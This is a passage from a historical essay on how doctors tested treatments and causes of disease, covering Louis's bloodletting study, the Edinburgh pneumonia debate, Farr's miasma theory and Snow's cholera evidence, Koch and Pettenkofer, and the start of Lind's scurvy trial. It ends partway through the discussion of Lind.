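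Others had counted before Louis. *To improve the evidence of medicine* (Trohler, 2000) traces the practice to eighteenth-century Britain, though nobody knows whether Louis had heard of the British work. His study stood out for how carefully he chose which patients to compare. He chose 77 who had all been in good health before they caught pneumonia. When researchers showed his description of a case to 43 modern chest physicians, all of them agreed that it was pneumonia.

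All 77 patients had been bled, so Louis compared those bled early with those bled late. According to the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia's account in the James Lind Library, doctors first bled 41 of them on days one to four of the illness and the other 36 on days five to nine. The illness was about three days shorter on average in the early group. But 18 of the 41 (44%) died, compared with 9 of the 36 (25%) in the late group. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd", because doctors expected prompt bleeding to save lives.

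Louis looked for other explanations. The two groups' average ages were close, at 41 and 38, but the early group contained nearly twice as many people over fifty, and he thought this must have affected mortality. He was probably right, since Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, calculates from Louis's records that the patients who died at La Charité were 49 years old on average and the survivors 35. Louis also considered whether the late group had already passed the worst of the illness, but he found no difference in the severity of the two groups' symptoms.

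Both results have a further problem, because patients could join the late group only if they were still alive and ill on the fifth day. The group therefore excluded anyone who died before then, which makes late bleeding look safer, and anyone who recovered before then, which makes the illness look longer. Both of Louis's findings could arise to some extent from these exclusions even if bleeding did nothing. Early deaths were probably not the main reason for the gap in mortality, since the fatal illnesses lasted about 19 days on average. But the patients who looked most ill may have been bled soonest, which would have widened the gap.

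When Morabia reanalysed the data with modern methods, the early group again did worse, with a p-value of 0.07. If the timing of the bleeding made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. He concludes that early bleeding is very unlikely to have protected anyone. That seems fair, although the difference in age weakens the case that it did harm. Every patient in the study was bled, so it cannot show whether bleeding was better or worse than no bleeding.

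Louis went on advising bloodletting, although later writers associate his study with its end. He wrote that his results set "narrow limits" to its usefulness, but he still recommended it for severe inflammation of an important organ, partly because it seemed to shorten the illness. He also preferred the lancet to leeches, for which he gave no figures.

### Objections to counting patients

Many doctors rejected the whole method, objecting mainly that no two patients are alike, so patients can't be grouped and counted. This was an old idea in humoral medicine, and an experienced doctor must have thought a table of deaths a crude substitute for knowing the patient. Brabin adds that the counts threatened doctors' standing, because they implied that someone with records could overrule a physician's judgement.

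Louis answered that doctors did not treat every case as unique. They gave much the same treatment to everyone with dysentery or painters' colic (a form of lead poisoning), and he claimed that it nearly always worked. In his 1835 book, *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires*, he also pointed out that the objection applied equally to every other way of learning about treatments. A doctor who says that bleeding has worked in his experience is also grouping patients together, but without writing the numbers down.

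He then imagined an epidemic in which doctors give one treatment to 500 patients, "taken indiscriminately", and another to 500 more. He argued that in groups of that size, the differences between individuals would balance out, so if more people died in one group, its treatment must be worse. He thought counting was necessary because nobody could assess each case exactly.

This reply is good but incomplete, because differences between patients balance out only if they have nothing to do with who receives which treatment. If doctors give one treatment to the patients who look sickest, a larger study only makes people more confident in the same wrong answer. Assigning treatments by lot, as van Helmont had proposed, removes this problem. It does not prevent other mistakes, such as recording the wrong cause of death more often in one group.

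### Bennett and Alison

Doctors argued about bloodletting most openly in Edinburgh, where they had largely stopped using it before the debate began. Warner describes how this happened. Doctors there distinguished strong, "sthenic" illnesses, with a hard, fast pulse and high temperature, from weak, "asthenic" ones. They bled patients for the first and gave food and alcohol for the second. The epidemic of relapsing fever that began in 1817 looked thoroughly sthenic. After wine and cold water had failed, doctors bled patients until they fainted, often after 20 to 24 ounces (roughly 600 millilitres). A man who was a student then remembered that it was hard to cross the hall without slipping on the blood. Each bout of the fever ends naturally after several days, so the treatment must have seemed to work very well.

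In 1831 there was another epidemic, this time of typhus. Doctors began by bleeding again, but their patients fainted after losing two or three ounces of blood. The doctors switched to alcohol and supportive care, and one physician at the Royal Infirmary gave up bleeding for fever altogether. By the 1850s doctors seldom bled people with pneumonia either. Yet they still defended the practice in print, and one British doctor called it "one of the grandest agents in the practice of medicine".

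William Pulteney Alison, the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, argued that since the early 1830s all inflammatory diseases, including pneumonia, had changed from the sthenic type to the asthenic. On this view, his colleagues were right not to bleed their patients, even though their predecessors had been right to do so. His reasons were that epidemic fevers had changed, as everyone agreed; that he had noticed inflammations in his own wards were weaker than before; and that homeopaths, who gave extremely diluted remedies and did not bleed, were having unexpected success with pneumonia.

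The homeopaths' patients were close to an untreated group, which medicine had always lacked. Their recovery suggested that people with pneumonia often get better without bleeding. Alison accepted that they recovered, but inferred that pneumonia had become milder. Other doctors suggested that the human body had changed instead, and blamed the potato blight, tobacco smoke, tea and coffee, or indoor life in towns.

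John Hughes Bennett, a younger professor who had spent four years studying in France and Germany, told his students in 1855 that inflammation had never changed and that the old bleedings had always been useless or harmful. He based this on what he saw under the microscope. He believed that in pneumonia, fluid from the blood leaked into the lung and clotted. Tiny particles in the clot then joined to form new cells, which broke down the clot so the body could remove it. He thought bleeding deprived these cells of the nourishment they needed, so he prescribed beef tea instead. Biologists have since established that cells come only from other cells, so his theory was false, though his conclusion was probably right.

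He also had numbers. Brabin lists 648 pneumonia patients treated by bleeding at the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary between 1839 and 1849, of whom 222 died. From 1849 to 1863, Bennett treated 115 without bleeding and lost three. Alison's theory also predicted fewer deaths in later years, so even this large drop did not refute it. Bennett had compared patients from different decades, so any change in the disease, in nursing or in the sort of people the hospital admitted would also affect his result. Comparing bled and unbled patients in the same year could have shown whether bleeding was harmful in the 1850s, but no experiment by then could have shown what it did in 1820.

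Most of Bennett's colleagues sided with Alison. Warner accepts that the theory had some basis in real changes in fevers, but thinks its popularity owed much to anxiety about the profession's status. Many of the leading doctors had bled patients heavily in their youth, and so had the teachers they admired. If Bennett was right, all of them had been harming people. Bennett had qualified only in 1837, so he had much less to regret.

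### The pneumonia figures today

Brabin collected the deaths that European and American hospitals reported between about 1820 and 1863, and compared patients whose doctors bled them with patients whose doctors did not. In total, 19.9% of the first group died and 12.8% of the second. Four investigators reported figures for both:

| Hospital and investigator | Deaths with bleeding | Deaths without bleeding |
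|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, Bennett | 222 of 648 (34.3%) | 3 of 115 (2.6%) |
| Vienna, Dietl | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |
| London, Todd | 4 of 25 (16.0%) | 6 of 53 (11.3%) |
| Stockholm, Huss | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%) | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%) |
| All hospitals | 527 of 2,648 (19.9%) | 447 of 3,486 (12.8%) |

Bleeding comes out worse in all four, but the size of the difference varies widely, and the overall gap depends heavily on Edinburgh. Without the figures that Bennett reported, which include a smaller series of 50 bled patients from before 1837, the death rates become 14.7% and 13.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Two hospitals in Milan had the opposite result before the mid-1820s, when 11.1% of the bled patients died at one and 22.1% of the unbled patients died at the other.

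Most of the unbled patients also came later than the bled ones, and hospitals differed in how they diagnosed pneumonia and what else they prescribed. Brabin considers the comparison unreliable for these reasons, though he thinks it points to harm on the whole. The comparison still makes a large benefit seem unlikely.

He also says some bleeding may have helped. Bacteria need iron, and two litres of blood contain almost 900 milligrams of it, about a quarter of the iron in a man's body. Removing a moderate amount of blood early might therefore slow an infection, while removing more would leave the patient anaemic and dehydrated. In the records from Paris and from a hospital in Boston, survivors who were bled within two days of falling ill recovered after about 12 days, and those bled later recovered after about 18. This comparison has the same problem as Louis's result, because a patient who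 was well by the fifth day could not be bled on the sixth.

No one has run a randomised trial of bleeding for pneumonia, in which chance decides who is bled. A trial would need about 420 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual modern standard, a difference as large as Brabin's overall figure. Louis imagined a trial with 500 in each group, which would have been big enough.

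### Why doctors stopped

It is unclear how much the counts did to persuade doctors to stop bleeding patients. The philosopher Joseph Agassi wrote in 1969 that doctors gave up bleeding only after somebody had "tested and refuted" the claim that it helped. The historian K. Codell Carter quotes this remark in *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine*, but in his account doctors dropped the treatment within about a generation and almost nobody argued against it. The dates in Edinburgh support Carter. Doctors there stopped bleeding fever patients in the early 1830s, long before Bennett's figures, because the patients fainted. Morabia finds the influence of Louis's study hard to assess, since Broussais was already losing support when the book came out. The counts may have mattered more for pneumonia. Brabin notes that within twenty years of Louis's work,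 doctors in six other countries were publishing death rates, and he believes these encouraged the decline.

Bennett gave the credit to pathology, the study of how disease changes the body. Pathology may have helped some doctors to give up bleeding, and Carter's *Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* reports that Alison himself granted that it had contributed. But new theories had not been enough before. *Brunonianism under the bed* observes that doctors in the eighteenth century expected theories to come and go while practice stayed the same. Bennett's theory also came after the change he wanted it to explain, and bacteriology, which historians also often mention, only took shape in the late 1870s.

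The change in disease that Alison described did occur in Scottish fevers, and it probably led doctors in Edinburgh to give up bloodletting. It does not explain why doctors stopped bleeding patients for pneumonia, or why doctors in other countries gave up the practice too.

For *När kroppen slöt sig och blev fast* ("When the body closed and became solid", 2018), Annelie Drakman read 8,800 yearly reports by 2,500 Swedish provincial doctors. She found that bloodletting disappeared from the reports without anyone having disproved or even disputed it. She attributes this to a new idea of the body. Until the 1860s, doctors thought of the body as open and tried to keep its fluids moving. In 1845 a farmer near Lake Vättern was bleeding to death from an axe wound to the head. The doctor found hardly any pulse, opened a vein at once, and examined the wound only after the pulse had risen. Opening a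 vein makes sense here if the aim was to restart a flow, but little sense if it was to correct an excess of blood. In *The Open Body Closed*, Drakman argues that doctors later came to see bleeding as a loss. By the 1870s, some were transfusing lamb's blood into patients, partly because they had moral doubts about taking blood from healthy people.

Her evidence is stronger on how doctors described the body than on why they changed their minds. Doctors who had stopped bleeding patients for some other reason might also have started to write about blood as something to preserve. The publisher of Carter's book goes further and states that bleeding "actually worked". If it did, doctors must have abandoned it for some reason other than failure. The pneumonia figures give little support to the claim that it worked, at least for survival.

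Edinburgh doctors probably first stopped bleeding patients because they saw them faint after losing two ounces of blood, which they could notice without a control group. They then saw many unbled people recover, which they had rarely had the chance to see before, and men like Bennett could compare them with earlier patients. The counts made it harder to return to bloodletting, though some doctors still wanted to. In 1890 the Edinburgh physician John Shand told his colleagues that "a wave in its favour" seemed to be coming. Two years later, William Osler wrote in his textbook that the profession had bled too much in the first half of the century and too little in the second, and that a timely bleeding might save lives in pneumonia.

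*The demise of bloodletting* (Thomas, 2014) cites a famous textbook that still described bleeding as appropriate for pneumonia in 1942. According to Brabin, Osler's recommendation lasted until the sixteenth edition of his textbook in 1947, where it was meant to relieve pressure in the veins of patients whose hearts were failing. By then doctors could treat pneumonia with penicillin.

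## Miasma theory and the cause of cholera

While doctors in Edinburgh argued about bleeding pneumonia patients, other British doctors were counting cholera deaths to find out what caused the disease. Cholera produces vomiting and watery diarrhoea so severe that patients can die of dehydration within hours. It reached England in 1831 and returned in 1848 and 1853. In 1849 it killed more than 53,000 people in England and Wales. People catch it by swallowing a bacterium, usually in water or food that contains traces of an infected person's faeces. Most Victorian doctors instead blamed miasma, the foul air from rotting matter. This idea was about as old as humoral theory, and careful measurement at first seemed to confirm it.

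### What bad air explained

William Farr made the best case for miasma. He compiled the statistics at the General Register Office, which recorded every death in England and Wales. His theory was more careful than the popular belief that bad smells cause disease. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, explains that Farr thought each epidemic disease had its own material cause, which multiplied in the victim's blood. He called the one for cholera "cholerine" and believed it was organic but not alive, and acted rather like a ferment. He thought it usually entered through the lungs, in vapours from sewage, damp soil and crowded bodies, but might form without any earlier case of the disease in extremely filthy places.

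Much of what people knew about cholera fitted this theory. The disease was worst in slums and ports, where the air was foul. Doctors who visited cholera patients seldom caught it, which seemed to count against contagion. The epidemic of 1849 also followed the temperature of the Thames. In his 1852 report, extracted in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, Farr recorded that weekly cholera deaths in London rose from 9 at the start of June, when the river was warming, to 2,026 in early September, then fell to one by the end of November, when the river was cold. Farr estimated that on a summer day about four million gallons of water evaporated from the polluted Thames into the air that Londoners breathed.

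### Farr's elevation formula

If the poison rose from the river and thinned out as it went up, people who lived on higher ground should have been safer. Farr grouped London's districts by their height above the Thames and found that they were. He also found a formula for the pattern:

C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two places, e and e′ are the heights of those places in feet, and a is a constant, which Farr set at 12.8. At 90 feet, 22 people in every 10,000 died, so the formula gives 22 × 102.8 / 22.8, or about 99, for a district at 10 feet. The actual figure was 102. Farr interpreted the constant as the average height above the ground at which Londoners, whose houses had upstairs rooms, spent their days and nights. If that average was about 13 feet, the death rate was inversely proportional to the height at which people lived.

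| Height above the Thames (feet) | Deaths per 10,000, from the formula | Deaths per 10,000, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

The pattern that Farr had found also appeared in data he had not used to build his formula. The medical officer of Liverpool grouped his districts by height and reported that they followed the same law. When cholera returned to London in 1853, a journal note called *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* gave the early death rates as 31 per 100,000 people below 20 feet, 16 between 20 and 40 feet, and 3 between 80 and 100 feet. A year later, *Results of the Cholera in 1854* claimed that an insurer could have used the figures from 1849 to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 to insure £1,000 on the lowest ground and £2 on the highest.

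Yet height itself did not protect anyone. London's higher districts also tended to have cleaner drinking water, so Farr's figures confounded the two effects. The low districts lay along the Thames, and most of those south of it drank water that private companies pumped from the river in the middle of the city, where the sewers emptied. In Farr's own report, 15 people in 10,000 died in districts that took their water from the Thames upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith, compared with 48 in districts supplied by smaller rivers and 123 in those supplied from the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. Of the nine lowest districts, Westminster had the fewest deaths and was the only one that did not buy water from South London's two main companies. Farr noticed this, but he regarded dirty water mainly as another source of vapour.

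*On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855), by the London doctor John Snow, lists other exceptions. At Brixton, 56 feet above the river, Farr's formula predicts about 33 deaths per 10,000 people, but the actual rate was 55. Merthyr Tydfil and Wolverhampton are much higher but suffered terribly. Three large institutions on very low ground in South London, one of them a gaol, had their own deep wells and almost escaped cholera. In *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004) reanalysed Farr's figures for 38 districts with eight possible explanations in the same model. They emphasise the water supply and did not find that elevation was the most important explanation.

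As long as the low districts drank the worst water, Farr's rule would have kept making good predictions, and new epidemics would not have revealed this mistake. Somebody had to find people who lived at the same height but drank different water to separate the effects of the two.

### Snow's theory and the Broad Street pump

Snow was a general practitioner who specialised in anaesthesia. He noted that most epidemic diseases started with fever but cholera started in the gut, and inferred that patients had swallowed something that multiplied there and left the body in their diarrhoea. Anyone who swallowed a trace of it could fall ill. This explained why doctors, who washed their hands and did not eat in the sickroom, usually escaped. It also explained why coal miners, who ate with dirty hands in pits without privies, suffered badly.

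Snow also compared towns that had changed their water supply between the epidemics of 1832 and 1849. In 1832, Exeter took its water from streams that received sewage, and 347 people died of cholera. It then moved its supply upstream, and in 1849 only 44 died. Hull replaced a scanty supply of clean spring water with water from a tidal river full of sewage, and its deaths rose from about 300 to 1,178. Either case alone would be weak evidence, because cholera might have grown milder or deadlier between the two epidemics, but a general change in the disease cannot explain both a fall in Exeter and a rise in Hull.

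The outbreak near Broad Street, in Soho, began on the night of 31 August 1854. More than 500 people who lived within 250 yards of one street corner fell fatally ill in ten days. Brody, Rip and colleagues, in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street*, point out that Snow already had his hypothesis when he arrived, and he went straight to the water supply. He looked into 83 deaths from the first three days:

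- Seventy-three of these people had lived closer to the Broad Street pump than to any other. According to their families or friends, 61 of them drank its water and six did not. Nobody could tell him about the remaining six.
- Ten had lived nearer to another pump. Five of their families sent to Broad Street anyway because they preferred the water, and three were children who went to school near the pump.

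He then looked for people nearby who should have died if the air was to blame. The workhouse in Poland Street had 535 inmates and houses with cholera on three sides, but it had its own well, and only five inmates died. At the death rate of the surrounding streets, more than a hundred would have died. None of the seventy or so men at the Broad Street brewery died. They drank malt liquor, and the brewery had its own well. At a percussion-cap factory in the same street, the owners kept two tubs of pump water for about 200 workers, 18 of whom died.

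A widow in Hampstead, several miles from Broad Street, had not been there for months, but she liked the water from its pump so much that a cart brought her a bottle of it. She drank some on 31 August and died two days later. A niece who also drank it and then went home to Islington died too. There were no other cases of cholera in either neighbourhood. Miasma theory cannot easily explain why only the people who drank the water fell ill in these two places.

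The epidemic was already subsiding when parish officials removed the pump handle on 8 September, so the famous story that Snow stopped it by having the handle removed is misleading. Fatal attacks had fallen from 143 on 1 September to 12 on the 8th, and three-quarters of the residents of the worst streets had already fled. Snow wrote that nobody could tell whether the water was still dangerous by then.

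Snow's evidence had other gaps. He found little visible impurity in the water, and the man who opened the well saw no hole in the brickwork. One reviewer objected that wells were so common in London that almost any outbreak would have had one near its centre. Snow's map marked each death with a black bar, but Shiode, Shiode and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality rates and the space-time patterns of John Snow’s cholera epidemic*, note that it does not show how many people lived at each address. A street might have had more bars because more people lived there.

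A parish committee, which Snow joined, later filled one of these gaps. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) describes how the committee found a cesspool at 40 Broad Street, inches from the decayed lining of the well. A five-month-old baby in the house had fallen ill just before the outbreak, and someone had rinsed the baby's nappies over the cesspool. Snow had missed this case because the register gave the cause of death as diarrhoea.

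### Two water companies in the same streets

Snow's best evidence came from South London. Water companies there had competed for individual houses during the 1830s, so the pipes of the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company ran down the same streets. In 1849 both sold filthy water from the central Thames. The Lambeth Company then moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, out of reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept its intake at Battersea. When cholera returned in 1854, neighbours in otherwise similar houses were drinking very different water.

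Snow asked the General Register Office for the address of everyone who died of cholera in these districts and went door to door to find out who supplied the water. Many tenants didn't know because their landlords paid the bill, so he took samples home and added silver nitrate, which forms a white solid with salt. Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about 38 grains of salt per gallon and Lambeth water less than one. The test worked partly because a dry summer had let seawater up the river as far as Battersea, which Snow learned only later. In January 1851, Southwark and Vauxhall water had contained about a twentieth as much salt.

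For the first seven weeks of the epidemic, he found:

| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55 |

(Snow printed 59 for the rest of London, but his own figures give 55.) The death rate in the Southwark and Vauxhall houses was eight to nine times as high overall. It was fourteen times as high in the first four weeks, with 286 deaths against 14, and about five times as high later in the epidemic. Snow expected the gap to shrink, because once enough people were ill, they also infected others at home.

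Where the supplies were mixed, this came close to an experiment. Neighbours lived at the same height and breathed the same air, so miasma could not easily explain why one household suffered much more than the next. Owners or occupiers had chosen the company years earlier, when both supplies were bad, and many residents did not know which water they had. No doctor could steer the sickliest people into one group, as may have happened with Louis's pneumonia patients. Snow thought "no experiment could have been devised" to test the matter more thoroughly. He was exaggerating a little, since an experimenter could have assigned the companies at random. Landlords who chose one company may have differed from those who chose the other, but it is hard to think of a difference that would multiply deaths by eight.

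The table does not show that experiment. When Snow wrote his book, he did not know how many houses each company supplied in each district, so he divided the deaths among each company's customers by all the houses it supplied across all districts. Of the 1,263 deaths among Southwark and Vauxhall customers, 738 were in districts where the Lambeth Company had no customers. The physician Edmund Parkes noticed this on a second reading and objected, rightly given the figures Snow had published, that those districts differed from the others in elevation, income and housing.

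Snow answered it in 1856, after the government had published house counts for smaller areas. *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* compares the two companies' customers within each district. In the last ten weeks of the epidemic, Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at more than three times the rate of Lambeth customers in every district that both companies served. Southwark and Vauxhall customers in these mixed districts also died at nearly the same rate as those in districts where the company had no competitor, so the neighbourhood seems to have mattered little.

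For those ten weeks, district registrars collected the information in Snow's place. They recorded 2,443 deaths among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 313 among Lambeth's, but could not determine the water supply for another 601. Even if all 601 had been Lambeth customers, Lambeth's death rate would still have been lower, at about 53 per 10,000 people compared with 92 for Southwark and Vauxhall.

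Another check uses the epidemic of 1849, when both companies sold dirty water. In the twelve districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854, an increase of 9%. In the sixteen districts that both supplied, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. If deaths in the second group had also risen by 9%, about 4,245 people would have died there in 1854, roughly 1,700 more than did. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the new intake, deaths in both groups would have changed in the same proportion.

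Coleman's *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* applies a modern version of this method and also treats the mixing of the pipes as a substitute for drawing lots. Both analyses support Snow's claim that water was the main cause. Tom Koch and Kenneth Denike had recently disputed the 1856 study. Coleman (2023), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, replies that they used the wrong statistical test and altered the original data because they had misread the historical record. The modern analyses leave little doubt that the water mattered, but they cannot show whether drinking it caused the harm.

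### Why the official inquiry rejected Snow

In 1854 the government's General Board of Health appointed a scientific committee, with Farr among its five members. Its investigators produced a 352-page appendix with measurements of temperature, rainfall, wind, cloud and ozone. They also tested the water and, like Snow, rated the Lambeth supply the best and the Southwark and Vauxhall supply among the worst. Yet the committee concluded that the influences behind the distribution of cholera in London "belong less to the water than to the air".

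The committee had some reasonable grounds for doubting Snow's explanation. At Broad Street, nobody had yet shown that sewage had entered the well, and Snow had not compared the share of pump drinkers who fell ill with the share among other residents. He could answer the second point only indirectly, with evidence from places such as the brewery and the workhouse. In South London, the committee accepted that foul water contributed to the deaths. But Farr could still argue that people breathed in vapour from the water in their cisterns and taps, so neighbours with different water supplies did not breathe quite the same air.

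Parkes later recalled another objection. In 1832, people had tasted and drunk the discharges of cholera patients without harm, and the washerwomen who cleaned the patients' linen had not suffered much more than anyone else. Snow seemed too ready to ignore such facts. Other doctors thought epidemics had many causes acting together, and Eyler judges that Snow was the dogmatic one by the standards of his time. Snow was right about how cholera spreads, but a cautious reader in 1855 had fair reasons to hesitate before accepting his theory.

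Arthur Hassall, the committee's microscopist, may well have seen the real cause of cholera. He found "myriads" of tiny moving organisms, which he called vibriones, in every sample of cholera diarrhoea he examined, and very few in healthy stools. He concluded that cholera had created good conditions for them in the gut, but his work could not establish whether the organisms caused the disease or the disease let them multiply. According to the course text *Establishing Causality*, Filippo Pacini identified the cholera bacterium in Italy the same year, and his discovery went unnoticed because miasma theory dominated there too.

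### What changed Farr's mind

Farr took Snow's idea more seriously than most of his colleagues did. He gave Snow unpublished addresses and ordered the registrars to record the water supply in cholera cases. By 1856 he thought water spread much of the poison, though he still believed it mostly entered the body through the lungs.

Cholera returned in 1866, eight years after Snow's death, and Farr saw early on that the deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company. According to *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021), 908 people died there in a single week, and the local medical officer still tried to clear the company of blame. Farr pressed for an investigation, which found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir at Old Ford that was contaminated with sewage from West Ham. The company had claimed that it no longer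 used the reservoir.

Farr also found that the epidemic had risen and fallen differently in East London than in the rest of the city. It ended suddenly there, which he attributed to changes the company made to its supply after the deaths became public. He now thought that personal contact, air and sewer vapour together accounted for at most five deaths per 10,000 people across London, and water for most of the rest. He had also been reading Louis Pasteur on fermentation and found a living or nearly living poison more plausible than he had in the 1840s, so he was readier to accept the strong evidence from East London.

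Farr never gave up his elevation law, and a modified version appears in his report on the 1866 epidemic. Snow had called the pattern a coincidence, but Farr could not believe that such a regular relationship meant nothing. He was right that it meant something, but it resulted from how Londoners got their water, not from height itself.

### Koch and Pettenkofer

In 1883 the German government sent the bacteriologist Robert Koch to Egypt and then to India. Koch found a comma-shaped bacterium in the intestines of people who had died of cholera, but not in those of people who had died of other diseases. He grew it outside the body, and in Calcutta he found it in a pond where people washed soiled linen and drew their drinking water. Snow had inferred that some living thing passed from gut to gut through water. Koch could now show it to other doctors and teach them how to look for it.

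Koch could not give animals cholera with the bacterium, so a sceptic could still argue, as Hassall had, that it was a result of the disease. Max von Pettenkofer, professor of hygiene in Munich, thought that a germ was necessary but could start an epidemic only after ripening in damp, porous soil, which depended on the groundwater level. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) says that Pettenkofer published a "monstrous collection" of cholera statistics in the 1880s but could not process it.

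On 7 October 1892, Pettenkofer, aged 73, tested his theory on himself. He swallowed bicarbonate of soda to neutralise his stomach acid, then drank a culture of Koch's bacterium. He had diarrhoea for several days but otherwise felt well. His pupil Rudolf Emmerich repeated the test ten days later, became somewhat more ill and also recovered. Pettenkofer concluded that the bacterium alone could not cause cholera.

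This was a brave and real experiment, but a poor test. Many people who swallow cholera bacteria have mild symptoms or none, depending on the dose, the strain and their immunity. Pettenkofer had survived cholera in 1854, which may have given him some protection. Suppose, for illustration, that one infected person in five becomes dangerously ill. The chance that two volunteers both escape is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so their survival is very weak evidence. It counts only against the claim that the bacterium always causes severe cholera, which Koch's theory did not require. Snow had already noted that many people drank from the Broad Street pump without falling ill. Both volunteers did get diarrhoea, and the bacteria multiplied in their bowels, which fits Koch's theory better than Pettenkofer's. The doctors who were reassured by the harmless tastings of 1832 had made the same mistake.

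### Hamburg in 1892

The neighboring cities of Hamburg and Altona provided a much larger comparison at the time. In August 1892 cholera broke out in Hamburg, which pumped its drinking water from the river Elbe without filtering it. About 17,000 people fell ill and 8,600 died, or roughly 134 deaths for every 10,000 residents. Altona took its water from the Elbe below the outlets of Hamburg's sewers, so it started with dirtier water, but it filtered the water slowly through beds of sand. Only about 23 in every 10,000 people died there, and some of them had probably caught the disease in Hamburg.

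The border between Hamburg and Altona ran through ordinary streets, and Koch showed that there were many cases of cholera on the Hamburg side and very few on the other. One group of houses inside Hamburg received Altona's water, and the people there escaped too. Neighbours shared the same air, as they had in South London. They also lived on the same soil above the same groundwater, so this time the comparison counted against Pettenkofer as well. Koch knew which bacterium the filters had to remove, and doctors could identify it in patients, so it was much harder to argue that the water had merely made the air fouler.

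### Sewers built for the wrong reason

Believers in miasma wanted to remove filth because it stank, and their efforts probably saved many lives. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that politicians approved Joseph Bazalgette's plan for sewers to carry London's waste to outlets east of the city. The main system was complete by 1875. Many of its supporters wanted to clean the air, but the sewers also kept a great deal of sewage out of the central Thames. London had no cholera epidemic after 1866.

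The sewers were not the only improvement that could have reduced cholera. A law of 1852 had already forced companies to improve their water, and inspectors watched them more closely after the scandal at Old Ford. During the 1866 outbreak, East London's part of the new sewers was unfinished, but its residents were also drinking contaminated water, so the outbreak cannot be used to separate the benefits of better drains and cleaner water.

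The same theory had earlier done serious harm. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes how, in the 1840s and 1850s, officials who believed in miasma banned cesspits in towns and had waste channelled straight into rivers, to remove the smell they thought dangerous from around people's homes. But Londoners drank from the river, so the reform moved sewage from under their houses into their drinking water. Snow wrote that the Thames at Battersea was fouler in 1849 than it had been at London Bridge in 1832, chiefly because water closets had replaced cesspools.

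A false theory can lead to useful actions if the supposed cause usually occurs together with the real one. Sewage smells and carries cholera, so a city that keeps it away from both homes and drinking water will have less disease, whichever theory its engineers believe. When the disease declines, they are likely to take this as proof of their theory. But the theory does not help them decide which parts of the work matter. Hamburg had built some of the most modern sewers in Europe after a great fire in 1842, yet it did not finish the sand filters for its water supply until 1893, the year after its cholera epidemic.

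People who feared bad smells also could not protect themselves from water that seemed clean. Almost everyone who used the Broad Street pump thought its water was pure, and some families walked past a nearer pump to get it.

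## Scurvy and modern treatments overturned by trials

Lemon juice almost rid the Royal Navy of scurvy around 1800, although naval doctors were wrong about how it worked. By the 1870s the navy had lost the cure without noticing. Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C, which people get mostly from fresh food. In people with scurvy, the gums swell, teeth loosen, old wounds start to hurt, and eventually death follows. A small daily amount of the vitamin prevents the disease. A sailor with scurvy only gets worse on the same rations, so natural recovery could not hide a treatment's failure as it had with bloodletting.

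### Lind's twelve sailors

In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on the warship Salisbury, picked out twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same basic diet. He divided them into six pairs and gave each pair a different daily treatment for a fortnight:

- a quart of cider
- 25 drops of dilute sulphuric acid, three times a day
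- two spoonfuls of vinegar, three times a day
- half a pint of sea water
- two oranges and a lemon
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed, radish root, balsam and myrrh

The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men who ate it was fit for duty. The other had recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the other patients. Thomas, who reprints the account, calls this the first deliberately planned controlled trial of a treatment, though al-Razi has a claim to an earlier one.

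Lind's trial had only twelve patients, two on each of six treatments. Even if every treatment had been useless, the two men who did best would have shared a treatment by chance one time in eleven. The speed of their recovery is stronger evidence that their treatment worked. Lind also gave sea water to two of his sickest patients, so it was not compared fairly with the other treatments. According to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*, some writers suspect that he made up the trial, because the patients do not appear on the ship's sick list.

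Whether or not the trial took place, Lind's account of it takes up four pages of a 450-page book, without a subheading, and he never clearly states that citrus juice cures scurvy. He thought the disease came from faulty digestion and had several causes, including bad air and lack of exercise, and he saw oranges as one of many things that helped. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that the trial looks much less decisive when read alongside the rest of his theory.

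Lind also recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours until it thickened into a syrup called "rob". The heating destroyed nearly all the vitamin C, and he never tested the syrup against fresh juice. Surgeons who tried the syrup found that it did little. Their tests were honest, but they didn't show whether fresh lemon juice worked.

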